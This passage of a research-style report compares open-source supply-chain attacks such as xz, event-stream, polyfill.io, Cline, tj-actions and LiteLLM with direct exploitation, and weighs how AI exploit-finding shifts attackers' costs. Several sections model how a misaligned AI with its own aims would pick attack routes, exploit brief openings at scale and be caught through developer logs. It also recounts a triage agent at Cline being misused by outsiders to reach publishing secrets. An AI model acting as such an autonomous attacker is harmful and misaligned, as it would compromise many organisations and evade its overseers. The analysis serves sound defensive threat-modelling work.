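| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | About 1,000 runs and several dozen findings | Staff, and turning a finding into access |
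| Mythos Preview on a known Linux flaw | Under $1,000 | One working exploit | Getting onto the machine first |

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the model produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects, but outside firms have reviewed only 1,900 of them. The firms confirmed 1,726, or about 91%. The reviewed sample probably wasn't random, so the confirmation rate for the rest may be lower. The model also tends to overrate severity. It rated eight of the 27 flaws that had received official identifiers as critical, but independent scoring and the affected projects upheld that rating for only one. Help Net Security puts the cost of finding a flaw worth acting on at a few thousand dollars, with no guarantee that it will be serious.

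AI models have quickly become much better at writing exploits. Anthropic gave its models 250 attempts at turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice. The test left out some of Firefox's main protections, and nobody outside Anthropic has repeated it, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well the models would do against a real browser. But both models were tested under the same conditions, so the increase from 2 to 181 still suggests a large improvement.

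In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic won't release the details behind its claims. If he is right that Mythos is no better, restricting access to it protects less than it seems to, because attackers could get similar results from models that anyone can use.

### Attackers have the same idea

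Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on many targets at once, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack. Google inferred the use of AI partly from the code, which was full of textbook explanations and included an invented severity score. The exploit bypassed a second login check in a popular administration tool but required a valid password, so it was much weaker than the exploits brokers pay millions for.

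The same report found strong interest among groups linked to China and North Korea. One North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. Some attackers also abuse free trials and cycle through many accounts, so they may pay less than Anthropic's figures suggest.

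Attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), whose main figures appear in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). That is a rise from about 11 a month to about 18. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, and n-days probably account for the rest of the increase. Google's researchers think attackers may be finding it easier to use AI to analyze patches and published announcements than to search for unknown flaws.

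A case from the autumn fits that explanation. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system that Google found on an attacker's exposed server. It watched for patches to popular web software, drafted exploits for the flaws they fixed and ran them automatically. Two months earlier, Google had reported seeing no fully autonomous system of this kind used against real targets. The server also held stolen data, so the system was probably more than an experiment. Google says that, for now, tools that run without restraint are easier to detect because they leave a noisy trail.

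### How long an n-day lasts

Attackers who use AI this way depend on victims being slow to patch, and many are. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, an article on telecoms company Verizon's annual data-breach report, organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, up from 32. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws, which makes it harder to decide what to patch first. Its data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI flaw-finding, so the backlog may have grown since.

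Attackers are much faster. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and a first group of attackers exploited it within four days of its public disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week. After two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software were disclosed in 2026, Riley reports, researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. A campaign that probably also used language models began four days after disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations.

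If an attacker is ready on day four and the victim patches on day 43, the attacker has 39 days to get in, slightly longer than the 34 days the xz backdoor lasted. An attacker who gets in before the patch can also keep access afterwards, because patching doesn't remove intruders.

N-days have drawbacks. Organisations that leave them unpatched tend to be careless, so an attacker who wants a well-defended target may still need a zero-day or a corrupted update. The attacker must also share victims with other attackers who read the announcement. The autonomous system that Google found came with scripts for removing access tools that rivals had left behind. But these drawbacks may not matter much to an attacker who mainly wants a large number of machines.

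### Which cost falls faster

AI reduces the effort needed for both routes, so the choice between them depends on where that effort falls faster. AI can do much of a persona's work, but a maintainer must still decide to trust the persona, and an attacker searching for flaws doesn't need that trust. More computing power immediately allows more searches, and a failed persona leaves a public history that others can study, which a failed search does not. On present evidence, the effort needed is probably falling faster for direct exploitation, especially of n-days. This judgement concerns access to many machines in general, and an attacker who needs lasting, exclusive access might weigh the two routes differently.

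Defenders could reverse this by running the same searches on the same code and fixing the flaws they find, which attackers can then no longer use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. Attackers may find the same flaws before they are patched, but afterwards unknown flaws in important software could become scarce. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, after a period that may be "tumultuous".

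More searching also makes it harder to keep a flaw exclusive. A flaw that cost $20,000 to find may cost the next finder the same or less, so an attacker who saves it for later risks losing it sooner. This makes stockpiling flaws less attractive relative to using them immediately.

If LWN is right that operations like xz are rare because attackers can exploit existing flaws instead, planting new flaws through the supply chain becomes more attractive once defenders have used AI to remove most of the old ones. But Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Although many of the others are probably of little use to an attacker, the ratio suggests that a shortage of known flaws isn't currently limiting attackers.

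## Which route have attackers chosen so far?

Attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws that become public each year, so most attackers should have little need for supply-chain attacks. Data on how real intrusions began seem consistent with this. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of break-in investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. In 2025, exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, accounting for 32% of the cases in which investigators could tell how the attacker got in. Third-party compromise, the category that sounds most like a supply-chain attack, accounted for 5%.

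That gap looks decisive, but Mandiant did not draw up its categories to compare these two routes.

### What Mandiant counts

Mandiant records an exploit when the attacker got in through a software flaw with a CVE identifier, its number in the public catalogue of known flaws. The category covers both zero-days and n-days, because a zero-day normally gets a number once somebody reports it. It probably misses some direct exploitation, because Mandiant lists SQL injection, an attack on the database behind a website, separately.

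Even the 5% figure covers a broader category than software supply-chain attacks. It counts third-party compromises, in which an attacker gets into one organisation's accounts or infrastructure and uses that foothold to reach others. An intruder who steals a service provider's keys and uses them to open its customers' accounts fits this definition without changing any code. A number of the 2025 cases began at companies that provide software as an online service.

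Mandiant gives no separate percentage for software supply-chain compromise. It mentions it only in a list of additional routes, along with SQL injection, password guessing, server compromise and ClickFix, a trick that persuades people to run a harmful command themselves. Routes without their own category total 13%. Even if supply-chain attacks made up all of that 13%, exploits would still be more than twice as common.

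Some supply-chain attacks may be counted under other categories, though. Mandiant attributed 9% of cases to stolen credentials, a label it usually applies when the first sign of an intrusion is an attacker logging in with a valid password. If a corrupted package stole that password from a programmer's laptop months earlier, investigators may find only the login. Another 10% of cases began with access that a different group had already gained, and that group could have got in by any route.

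### Why Verizon's figure is so much higher

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, using data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensics firms. Attackers began 31% of the breaches by exploiting a flaw, almost the same share as in Mandiant's cases. Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. That 30% was already double the previous year's share, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

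Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), calls the 48% "third-party supply chain breaches". Anyone who reads only that line could conclude that nearly half of all breaches are attacks like SolarWinds.

Verizon's definition is much wider. A breach counts if the attacker got in through a flaw in a vendor's product or a back door planted in it. Verizon's example of a back door is SolarWinds. A breach also counts if the vendor was holding the victim's data, as when thieves used stolen customer accounts on the data platform Snowflake. It counts too if the attacker reached the victim through a vendor's network connection or login details, as in the break-in at the retailer Target more than a decade ago.

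Of these, only the planted back door is clearly a supply-chain attack as defined here. An attack through an ordinary flaw in a vendor's product is direct exploitation, yet Verizon says most of its breaches involving exploited flaws fall under this part of the definition. Cl0p's Oracle campaign would therefore count towards both the 31% and the 48%.

The overlap is roughly 14 to 28 of the 48 percentage points, if between half and all of the breaches in the 31% also count as third-party. Verizon takes the 31% from about 20,000 breaches, leaving out errors and insider misuse, so it equals about 28% of the whole set. The rest of the 48 points still includes Snowflake-style account theft and break-ins through a vendor's connection.

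The industry figures in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) are consistent with exploited flaws accounting for much of the third-party figure. Exploited flaws began 38% of breaches in manufacturing, 34% in education, 22% in finance and 20% in healthcare. Third parties were involved in 61%, 40%, 34% and 32% of breaches, respectively. The industries rank in the same order on both measures, though four industries are too few to prove much.

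| Figure for 2025 | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, exploits | 32% | Investigations that began with a numbered software flaw |
| Mandiant, third-party compromise | 5% | Investigations that began at another organisation, including online services |
| Mandiant, all other routes | 13% | Software supply-chain compromise, password guessing and several other methods |
| Verizon, exploited flaws | 31% | Breaches that began with a software flaw |
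| Verizon, third-party involvement | 48% | Breaches involving a vendor's flaw, back door, data storage or connection |

### What the shares leave out

None of these figures includes the xz operation. Verizon counts a breach only when it is confirmed that someone obtained data without authorisation, and Mandiant needs a victim to investigate. An operation has no victims if it fails before compromising anyone or is still winning a maintainer's trust. The figures also omit failed exploits, but a trust-building operation can run for years before it has a victim, so the figures could miss many of them.

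Extortionists have to reveal themselves to their victims, so they are easier to detect than spies, who try to stay hidden. In 14% of Mandiant's cases the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, usually through a ransom note. The median intrusion lasted 14 days before anyone detected it, compared with 122 days for espionage. Jurgen Kutscher (2026), in a company post with the same title as the full report, *M-Trends 2026*, adds that some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, whereas organisations commonly keep their logs for 90. When an intrusion outlasts the logs, the record of how the attacker got in is gone by the time anyone looks, and the case drops out of the percentages. This doesn't necessarily make supply-chain attacks look rarer than they are, because Kutscher is describing intruders on routers and similar devices, many of whom may well have used exploits.

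A single decision by an attacker can also produce many of the cases in these figures. The malware that Mandiant found most often in 2025 came from the Oracle campaign and turned up in 3.2% of its investigations, because one group chose to exploit one flaw. Verizon's figures have the same problem, perhaps more severely, because its team has stepped up its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns. That change may account for part of the rise in both of its headline shares.

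Supply-chain attacks can have more victims than any ordinary campaign. *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes several. In one, in September 2025, attackers corrupted debug and chalk, two very popular npm packages. AWS cites an estimate by the security firm Wiz that this affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours, but AWS gives no figure for how many of them lost anything.

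Suppose that in one year attackers run 1,000 exploit campaigns that reach ten organisations each, and a single package compromise that reaches 10,000. The package compromise is 0.1% of the campaigns but half of the organisations reached. If every exploit victim suffers a theft but only one in a hundred package victims does, the package compromise accounts for 1% of the thefts. Of these three measures, the share of organisations reached is the most relevant to an attacker who wants broad access, and neither Mandiant nor Verizon measures it.

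The entry-route figures still show fairly firmly that most investigated intrusions do not begin with corrupted software, and that many groups routinely exploit existing flaws. The figures don't show which route gives more access for the same effort, because nobody counts the attempts.

### Spies whose targets share a supplier

Espionage groups have good reason to use the supply chain. If the ministries and companies they want to watch all buy the same product, compromising its vendor can give them access to all of those organisations, including the ones that patch promptly. SolarWinds suited this purpose well because large organisations used its Orion product to manage their networks.

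The drawback is that many bystanders might notice. Suppose a service wants access to 50 organisations and breaks into each one separately, with a 5% chance each time that the victim notices and exposes the method. The chance of at least one exposure is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Now suppose the service instead corrupts an update that 5,000 organisations install, including the 50. To keep the overall risk at 92%, the chance of exposure per victim must fall to about 0.05%, a hundredth of what it was. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that victims notice independently of one another. But it helps to explain why the SolarWinds intruders did further work on only a few of their victims.

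Spies also go through service providers to reach particular customers. Mandiant traces one operation from a provider of online software to a US legal organisation and a US government body, and tentatively links it to a group it calls UNC5221. The intruders got into the provider through a weakness in one of its web systems, and they wanted files on national security and international trade. They corrupted no software, so this was not a supply-chain attack in the strict sense. Investigators would record the same operation as direct exploitation at the provider and as third-party compromise at either customer.

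UNC5221 also uses zero-days against equipment at the edge of its victims' networks. Charrier and colleagues attribute at least ten of 2025's zero-days to China-linked espionage groups, including UNC5221, which is double the previous year's count for those groups. These groups often get long-lasting access through poorly monitored routers, although such access was supposed to be one of the main reasons for a patient attacker to use the supply chain.

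### Did North Korea switch routes?

The clearest apparent case of attackers abandoning zero-days for supply-chain attacks comes from North Korea. Google attributed five zero-days to the country's state groups in 2024 and none in 2025. Over the same period, according to AWS, one North Korean group began corrupting npm packages. It corrupted a little-used package called typo-crypto in March 2025, then debug and chalk that September. In March 2026 it corrupted axios, which developers download more than 100 million times a week. For the three popular packages, the group deceived a trusted maintainer and then published a malicious update.

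AWS makes this attribution with medium confidence, based on reused code, similar methods and the servers that controlled the malware. Only the axios attack had been publicly linked to the group before. According to MeriTalk's *Amazon links North Korea to open source software attacks*, Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, told reporters that the motive was money and that a few very popular packages give access to thousands of victims "almost simultaneously". AWS's post describes this approach as far more efficient than attacking organisations one at a time, but gives no cost estimate for either.

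The timing fits a switch from zero-days to supply-chain attacks quite well. AWS thinks that the group used typo-crypto, which had few downloads, as a test for the bigger attacks. If so, the group was already preparing supply-chain attacks early in the same year that the zero-days stopped.

Google attributed no zero-days to North Korean groups in 2025, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google counts only zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed. It could attribute fewer than half of those, so some of the others may have been North Korean. The numbers are also very small. If North Korean groups normally used five zero-days a year, each independently of the rest, a year with none would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But one operation often needs several flaws, so the uses may not be independent. If the five came from just two operations, and two operations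 a year is normal, a year with none would happen about 14% of the time.

It is also unclear whether the same people changed their habits. Google's count covers all of North Korea's state groups, whereas AWS describes one of them. Neither source shows a group that used to buy or develop zero-days moving its money and staff to packages, which a real substitution would require. The country's hackers have not given up on direct exploitation either, since one group was using AI to test exploits in 2026.

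A simpler explanation is that the group may have turned to compromising packages because this suited skills it already had, regardless of the supply of zero-days. It also took part in North Korea's schemes to place remote IT workers in foreign companies, according to SC Media's *Amazon attributes axios, debug, chalk NPM attacks to DPRK’s Sapphire Sleet*. These workers get hired under false or stolen identities and send their earnings home. A group with that experience already knows how to deceive people in the software industry, and it needs the same skill to fool a maintainer.

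The IT workers are also rare evidence of how patient a state can be with false identities. In Mandiant's cases, the workers went undetected for a median of 122 days, and several cases lasted more than a year. But a false employee draws a salary the whole time, while the people behind Jia Tan earned nothing for more than two years. North Korea's record is therefore good evidence that a state will run long deceptions that bring in money throughout, but much weaker evidence that it would wait years for a single reward.

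North Korean hackers took up package attacks in a year when Google saw them use no zero-days, but the two findings don't show that package attacks replaced zero-days.

### What has favoured each route

Direct exploitation does well because old flaws keep working. Verizon looked at 991 flaws from CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities that attackers were still using in the past year. For nearly half of them, sensors detected attacks on 96% of days on average. Only a fifth of these had entered the public catalogue in 2024 or 2025, so owners had had a long time to fix most of them. An attacker who will take any victim can keep breaking into unpatched machines for years.

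Direct exploitation is also faster, especially when the exposed machine itself holds something valuable. The three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most in 2025 were all in servers that large organisations use for their finances, operations or documents. At least four groups probably used one of them, in SAP's NetWeaver software, before there was a patch, and at least six more used it afterwards. An extortion gang with wages to pay has little reason to spend two years winning a maintainer's trust when flaws like these keep appearing.

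Supply-chain attacks have appealed to two kinds of attacker. A spy service may want access to particular organisations that defend themselves well and share a supplier. A thief may be able to profit from almost anyone. The North Korean group, for example, spreads malware that steals cryptocurrency, so it loses little by having no control over which computers install its code. Neither kind of attacker has to take the trust-building route. The attacks on SolarWinds, debug, chalk and axios all depended on authority that somebody else had already earned.

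AWS reports that some attackers publish a useful package and maintain it honestly for weeks or months before turning it against its users. It places the attacks on debug, chalk and axios in the same tradition as xz, on the grounds that each attacker treated legitimacy as something to use up in a single attack. An important difference is that Jia Tan had to work to build that legitimacy, while the North Korean group took it from maintainers who already had it. AWS does not name any packages from the slower campaigns or say how many campaigns there were, so xz remains the only well-documented case of an attacker spending years building trust.

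### How far does this predict an AI's choice?

People made all these choices, and people rarely choose a route on its merits alone. They use the skills their group already has, such as writing exploits or deceiving people. They also have to pay wages every month and show their managers results within the year. An AI that can do both kinds of work and has no payroll would not have those particular reasons for its choice.

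The evidence about targets should carry over better to AI attackers. Machines stay unpatched and routers go unmonitored whoever is attacking, so a tireless attacker would find the same openings as human attackers, and might get more out of them. Verizon's analysts studied about 1,000 flaws over six years and found that the longer a flaw had gone unused, the less likely anyone was to exploit it again. The probability roughly halved after 30 days, again by 90 days and again by about nine months. They connect this with the limits on how many exploits attackers can develop and maintain at once, and warn that AI could remove those limits. An attacker able to run thousands of operations could keep trying every old flaw indefinitely, which would make direct exploitation more attractive than the record of human attacks suggests.

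Early evidence about attackers who use AI comes from Verizon, which worked with Anthropic on data from 793 users whom Anthropic had acted against for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. Among the methods of getting in for which these users sought help, phishing made up 44%, exploiting flaws 32%, and everything else 24%. For most of the techniques they asked about, dozens of tools already existed, and less than 2.5% of the techniques were rare by Verizon's measure. This suggests that AI has so far changed the pace of attacks more than the choice of route.

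This sample has a serious gap, however, because Anthropic could include only users whose behaviour looked malicious. A persona that asks for help with a bug fix or a Spanish translation looks like an honest volunteer until it attacks, so such data are least likely to contain the method most relevant to xz. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, and the figures from that year therefore describe a period when AI was still mainly an assistant.

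Past attacks by humans are a better guide to how a criminal gang or spy service using AI agents would behave than to how an AI pursuing its own aims would. The gang would still need income, and the spy service would still want to enter particular organisations. An AI with its own aims might need neither money nor any particular organisation's secrets, and none of the cases here involves such an attacker.

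## Can an attacker get one-to-many reach without years of trust-building?

Most attackers who have corrupted popular open-source packages did so without spending years building trust. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, by a professional maintainer of software for the Go language, traces 18 cases back to the attacker's first way in. Five began with phishing, in which a maintainer enters login details on a fake page. Five began with an unsafe setting in an automated build system, and another five with a leaked credential, though the cause is partly a guess in three of those last five. One relied on expired web domains and old usernames. In the remaining two, xz and polyfill.io, the owner handed control to the attacker, and only xz involved years of gaining a maintainer's trust.

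The survey covers only attacks that somebody noticed. It also leaves out packages that were malicious from the start, and one of the phishing campaigns may have had no victims. But the other cases are enough to show that an attacker can reach many targets without spending years building trust. How much access these attackers gained, and how long they kept it, varied a good deal.

### Handoff: event-stream

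In 2018, event-stream, an npm package for handling streams of data, had about 1.9 million downloads a week, but its owner, Dominic Tarr, no longer wanted to maintain it. According to the security firm Snyk, an account called right9ctrl offered to help, and Tarr gave it publishing rights. The programming blog Haacked (2018) reports that the account had already made real contributions, so the case involved some trust-building, but apparently far less than xz.

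npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) dates the next step to 9 September, when the new maintainer added a malicious dependency. On 20 November a developer raised the alarm on the project's page, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting flatmap-stream package, versions*. npm's security team heard about it on 26 November and removed the package that day. The attack had by then lasted up to 78 days, and the last six of those came after the public warning.

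Grander and Tal's *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor* puts the number of downloads before discovery at 8 million. CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* roughly estimates more than 12 million. Build systems download the same package repeatedly, so neither figure is a count of victims. The code also did nothing on most of the machines it reached. npm found that it acted only when developers of the Copay wallet app built a new version, and that it then stole keys from accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay at first said no such version had reached the public, but later confirmed that several had.

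The attacker used a very widely used package to target a single company's customers. Almost everyone who installs a package sees nothing wrong when an attack is this narrow, which probably helps explain why this one lasted for weeks.

### Purchase: polyfill.io

Polyfill is a JavaScript library that helps older browsers run newer websites. Many sites had each visitor's browser load it from polyfill.io instead of hosting their own copy. Whoever owned that domain could change the code on all of those sites at once.

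SecurityWeek's *Polyfill Supply Chain Attack Hits Over 100k Websites* reports that a company called Funnull bought the address and the project's GitHub account in February 2024, and that the sale worried some people straight away. Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites*, published on 25 June 2024, showed that the address was sending some mobile visitors to a sports-betting site. Some users had evidently noticed earlier, because Sansec found that complaints on the project's GitHub page quickly disappeared. The redirects began within about four months of the sale, but the exact date is unclear.

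By 27 June, the web-traffic company Cloudflare was replacing the script with its own version, and the registrar Namecheap had put the polyfill.io domain on hold. Because the sites fetched the code afresh from that domain, cutting it off quickly stopped the attack almost everywhere.

Estimates of the Polyfill attack's reach differ by a factor of nearly five. cside's *The Polyfill[.]io web supply chain attack* puts the number of affected sites above 490,000 and says that the familiar figure of 100,000 was only the default result limit in the search tool people used. This explanation is plausible, but cside has an interest in the correction because it is a security vendor and says it was the first to report the higher number.

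Funnull seems to have wanted traffic more than access. The US government sanctioned the company in May 2025 for supporting investment scams. The US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* says Funnull bought a code repository and altered it to send visitors to scam and gambling sites. A redirect reaches many people but doesn't give the attacker control of their computers. The same purchase could have been used for worse purposes, and it didn't require a persona.

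### Stolen publishing rights: Cline

Cline is an AI coding assistant, one version of which is an npm package. In December 2025 its developers set up an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that outsiders could misuse the agent to reach the secrets that Cline used to publish its software. Rizwan (2026) says in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, that Khan reported this on 1 January and that the company did not act until he went public on 9 February.

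Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its publishing credentials. But someone deleted the wrong npm token (a digital key that lets a program act for an account), and the exposed one kept working. The management page where staff checked for active tokens showed none. Eight days later, on 17 February, an unknown party used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0.

The new version silently installed a second program, the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, and changed nothing else. Rizwan calls this harmless, but Likhith (2026), writing for the security firm StepSecurity, calls the added script malicious because it installed software that users had not asked for. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after publication, but Cline took about eight hours to withdraw it. The release had about 4,000 downloads in that time.

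Detection was therefore fast, but removal was slow. Cline was also unusually lucky that its attacker, who could publish anything under its name, used that access for what looks like a prank or a demonstration. According to the post-mortem, the company has since removed the agent and stopped using long-lived npm tokens.

### A compromised build pipeline: tj-actions

Programmers on GitHub can build a pipeline from ready-made parts called actions. More than 23,000 repositories used one called tj-actions/changed-files, which identifies the files a change affects. In March 2025, attackers altered it to print the pipelines' passwords and keys in their logs, which anyone can read if the project is public.

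*GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, written by Gil, Hahami and colleagues for the security firm Palo Alto Networks, traces the attack back through three projects. On 6 December 2024, the attackers stole a token belonging to a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that looks for errors in Java code. They did not use it until 11 March 2025, when it led them to a token for a second project, reviewdog. This gave them access to tj-actions, whose pipeline used a reviewdog action. The attackers did not need to earn any of these maintainers' trust. Investigators at first suspected reviewdog's practice of automatically giving contributors write access, but the cause turned out to be the stolen token.

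Each stage of the attack was short. According to CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), the reviewdog action was dangerous for less than two hours. The attackers then targeted the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. One of its open-source projects ran the corrupted code on the afternoon of 14 March. Coinbase removed the affected part of its pipeline 87 minutes later, and the attackers could not use what they had taken. Twenty minutes after the removal, they used the corrupted action against everyone who ran it. Researchers detected the attack the same day.

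SecurityWeek reports that about 160,000 projects depended on the action directly or indirectly, but only 218 repositories exposed secrets, which is under 1% of the direct users and about 0.14% of all dependent projects. Gil and colleagues cannot explain why such careful attackers finished with something so conspicuous. They can only guess that the attackers spent the three idle months watching for a valuable target to start using the action, since Coinbase's project began using tj-actions on 7 March, four days before the attackers moved.

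If that guess is right, this shortcut also took patience, but much less effort than Jia Tan's approach, because the attackers had no patches to write and no maintainer to please while they waited. They risked the token no longer working, since its owner could have replaced it at any time without knowing it had been stolen.

### Self-spreading malware and chained attacks

A maintainer's computer often holds the credentials for publishing several packages, so one compromise can lead to many. Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that copies itself from one machine to another), spread through npm this way in 2025. The *Retrospective Survey* describes how it stole publishing tokens from the machines it reached and used them to release corrupted versions of more packages. When other maintainers installed those versions, it could steal their tokens too.

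A worm's growth depends on R, the number of new maintainers that each compromised maintainer leads to on average. The total after n rounds is 1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ. If R is 3, one compromised maintainer becomes 364 after five rounds, but if R is 0.5, the total never reaches 2. Defenders can therefore contain a worm without blocking every infection if they remove packages and cancel tokens fast enough to keep R below 1. A fast-growing worm makes that more likely because it alarms many people at once.

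The biggest campaign of early 2026 also depended on one compromise leading to others. It started with Trivy, Aqua Security's free tool for scanning software for known flaws. OpenSourceMalware (2026), whose head researcher noticed the compromise on 19 March, attributes it to a group called TeamPCP. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026), a government advisory, says the group then corrupted other open-source projects with malware that stole credentials.

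One of them was LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use AI models from many companies. Its developers ran Trivy in their build pipeline as a safety check. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the university METU to its users, quotes the developers as saying they believe the attack on them began with Trivy. In LiteLLM's own account, *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say that the first corrupted version appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and a second soon after. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes.

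The malware also spread by itself, but it moved deeper into each victim's systems instead of spreading through packages to new victims, as Shai-Hulud did. FutureSearch, which first reported the release to PyPI, describes the malware in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) as stealing credentials and spreading to Kubernetes clusters, the groups of servers on which many companies run their applications. FutureSearch also saw hundreds of bots spam the public discussion of the attack while people were trying to work out what had happened.

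People outside TeamPCP knew about the Trivy compromise five days before the LiteLLM release, but that did not prevent it. In a chain of compromises, discovering one ends the campaign only if everyone downstream replaces their keys before the attackers use them.

Forty minutes was long enough to do lasting damage. The security vendor NopalCyber (2026) estimates that the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises exposed 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines, and cites a July FBI advisory on the continuing danger from the stolen credentials. The number of actual victims may be much smaller, because the estimate is a reconstruction and measures exposure rather than theft.

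LiteLLM paused its releases and rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks. Its *Security Update* (2026) announced the first clean version on 30 March. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) report in *Contained* that attackers got into the release pipeline again on 21 October, less than seven months later, and published another version that stole credentials. They write that the attackers had to defeat several independent controls this time, so the rebuilt pipeline was presumably a harder target.

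### Speed against quiet

The table compares these cases with xz. It omits Shai-Hulud because a worm has no single release whose reach and lifespan could be compared with the others. "Removal" refers only to the corrupted release or script, and attackers may have kept the access they gained through it for longer.

| Case and route | Preparation | Reach | Time to detection | Time to removal | Access afterwards |
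|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz, trust-building | 848 days | Test and development versions of several Linux distributions | 34 days | 34 days | No known use |
| event-stream, handoff | Unknown, with some real contributions | At least 8 million downloads, one app targeted | Up to 72 days | Up to 78 days | Stolen wallet keys, number unknown |
| polyfill.io, purchase | Up to about 4 months after the sale | 100,000 to 490,000 websites | Unknown, at most about 4 months | 2 days after the public report | Probably none |
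| Cline, stolen publishing rights | Unknown, at most 58 days | About 4,000 downloads | 14 minutes | About 8 hours | None reported |
| tj-actions, build pipeline | 98 days, mostly idle | Over 23,000 repositories, 218 with exposed secrets | Same day | Within about a day | Until owners replaced their secrets |
| LiteLLM (March 2026), chained | Unknown, 5 days after the Trivy news | Unknown for LiteLLM alone | Under 40 minutes | About 40 minutes | Until owners replaced their credentials |

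The three most recent shortcuts were public knowledge within a day, two of them within an hour. Part of the reason may be that registries and security firms now check new releases automatically (see "Does defenders' use of AI close one route faster than the other?"). The attackers also made their malware easier to notice by stealing from everyone who installed it, whereas the event-stream code targeted only one company.

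Recent attacks that took shortcuts have largely been fast and conspicuous, as is usually expected. Trust-building is slower, but it has been less quiet than the people behind Jia Tan intended. Their backdoor survived for 34 days, and the one in event-stream possibly for twice as long. A backdoor that still worked after years would justify their route, but nobody has publicly documented one planted by a persona that had earned maintainers' trust.

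A short life also matters less if the package is popular enough. For example, axios has 100 million weekly downloads, or almost 600,000 an hour, so a corrupted version that lasted 40 minutes could account for up to 400,000 downloads. The real number would be lower because many projects stay on older versions, and far fewer separate machines would be involved, but the total could still be very large.

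An attacker who fails at a shortcut can also try again soon. Suppose each attempt takes a month and one in ten succeeds. In the 848 days that Jia Tan spent preparing, an attacker could make 28 attempts one after another, with about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^28). A single trust-building operation would need a 95% chance of working to match that. The attempt length and success rate are invented, and the attempts would not be independent, because defenders learn from each one they catch.

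### What patience and automation would add

Patience can also help with the shortcuts, as the idle months in the tj-actions case suggest, but being able to act quickly on many openings helps more.

These openings tend to be brief. Cline's exposed token kept working for eight days after the public warning only because of a mistake. After the Trivy news, every affected project had to replace its keys before an attacker used them. A human group can track a handful of such openings at once, while an AI system monitoring continuously could track thousands and act within minutes.

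Automation would also help attackers use the credentials they steal. One person spending five minutes on each of the 434,000 pipelines in NopalCyber's estimate would need about 18 years of full-time work, and owners would have replaced most of the credentials long before the end. A group that could sort through the pipelines in a day would gain far more from the same 40 minutes. Ordinary software can already do some of this. Shai-Hulud, for example, reused stolen tokens without waiting for instructions. The gain from AI therefore lies mainly in the parts that require judgement about an unfamiliar system.

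How useful these shortcuts are depends on how much the attacker would lose by being noticed. A criminal gang loses little when a registry removes its package, provided it has already copied the credentials and nobody can identify its members. TeamPCP carried on for days after researchers had named it. A spy service that wants to read a ministry's files for years has more reason to avoid an attack that security firms will analyze within hours, though it could also take a shortcut and target narrowly, as the event-stream attacker did.

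When a corrupted package is discovered, investigators trace it to stolen tokens and deleted accounts, which protect a human group fairly well. These would protect an AI pursuing its own aims much less if its developers kept records of what it did and had a reason to check them that day.

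## What is patience worth to an attacker that does not tire?

Most shortcuts succeed or fail within weeks or months. The people behind Jia Tan worked for 848 days, about 2.3 years, before they could expect any return, so building trust has to offer something extra to make up for the wait. An AI attacker has cheap labour and doesn't get bored, but it may still care how soon the reward arrives.

### What waiting takes

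An attacker must constantly maintain its persona, which took an estimated 1.2 to 3.5 person-years of work in the xz attack. If an AI does that work for little money, a long wait is only slightly more expensive than a short one.

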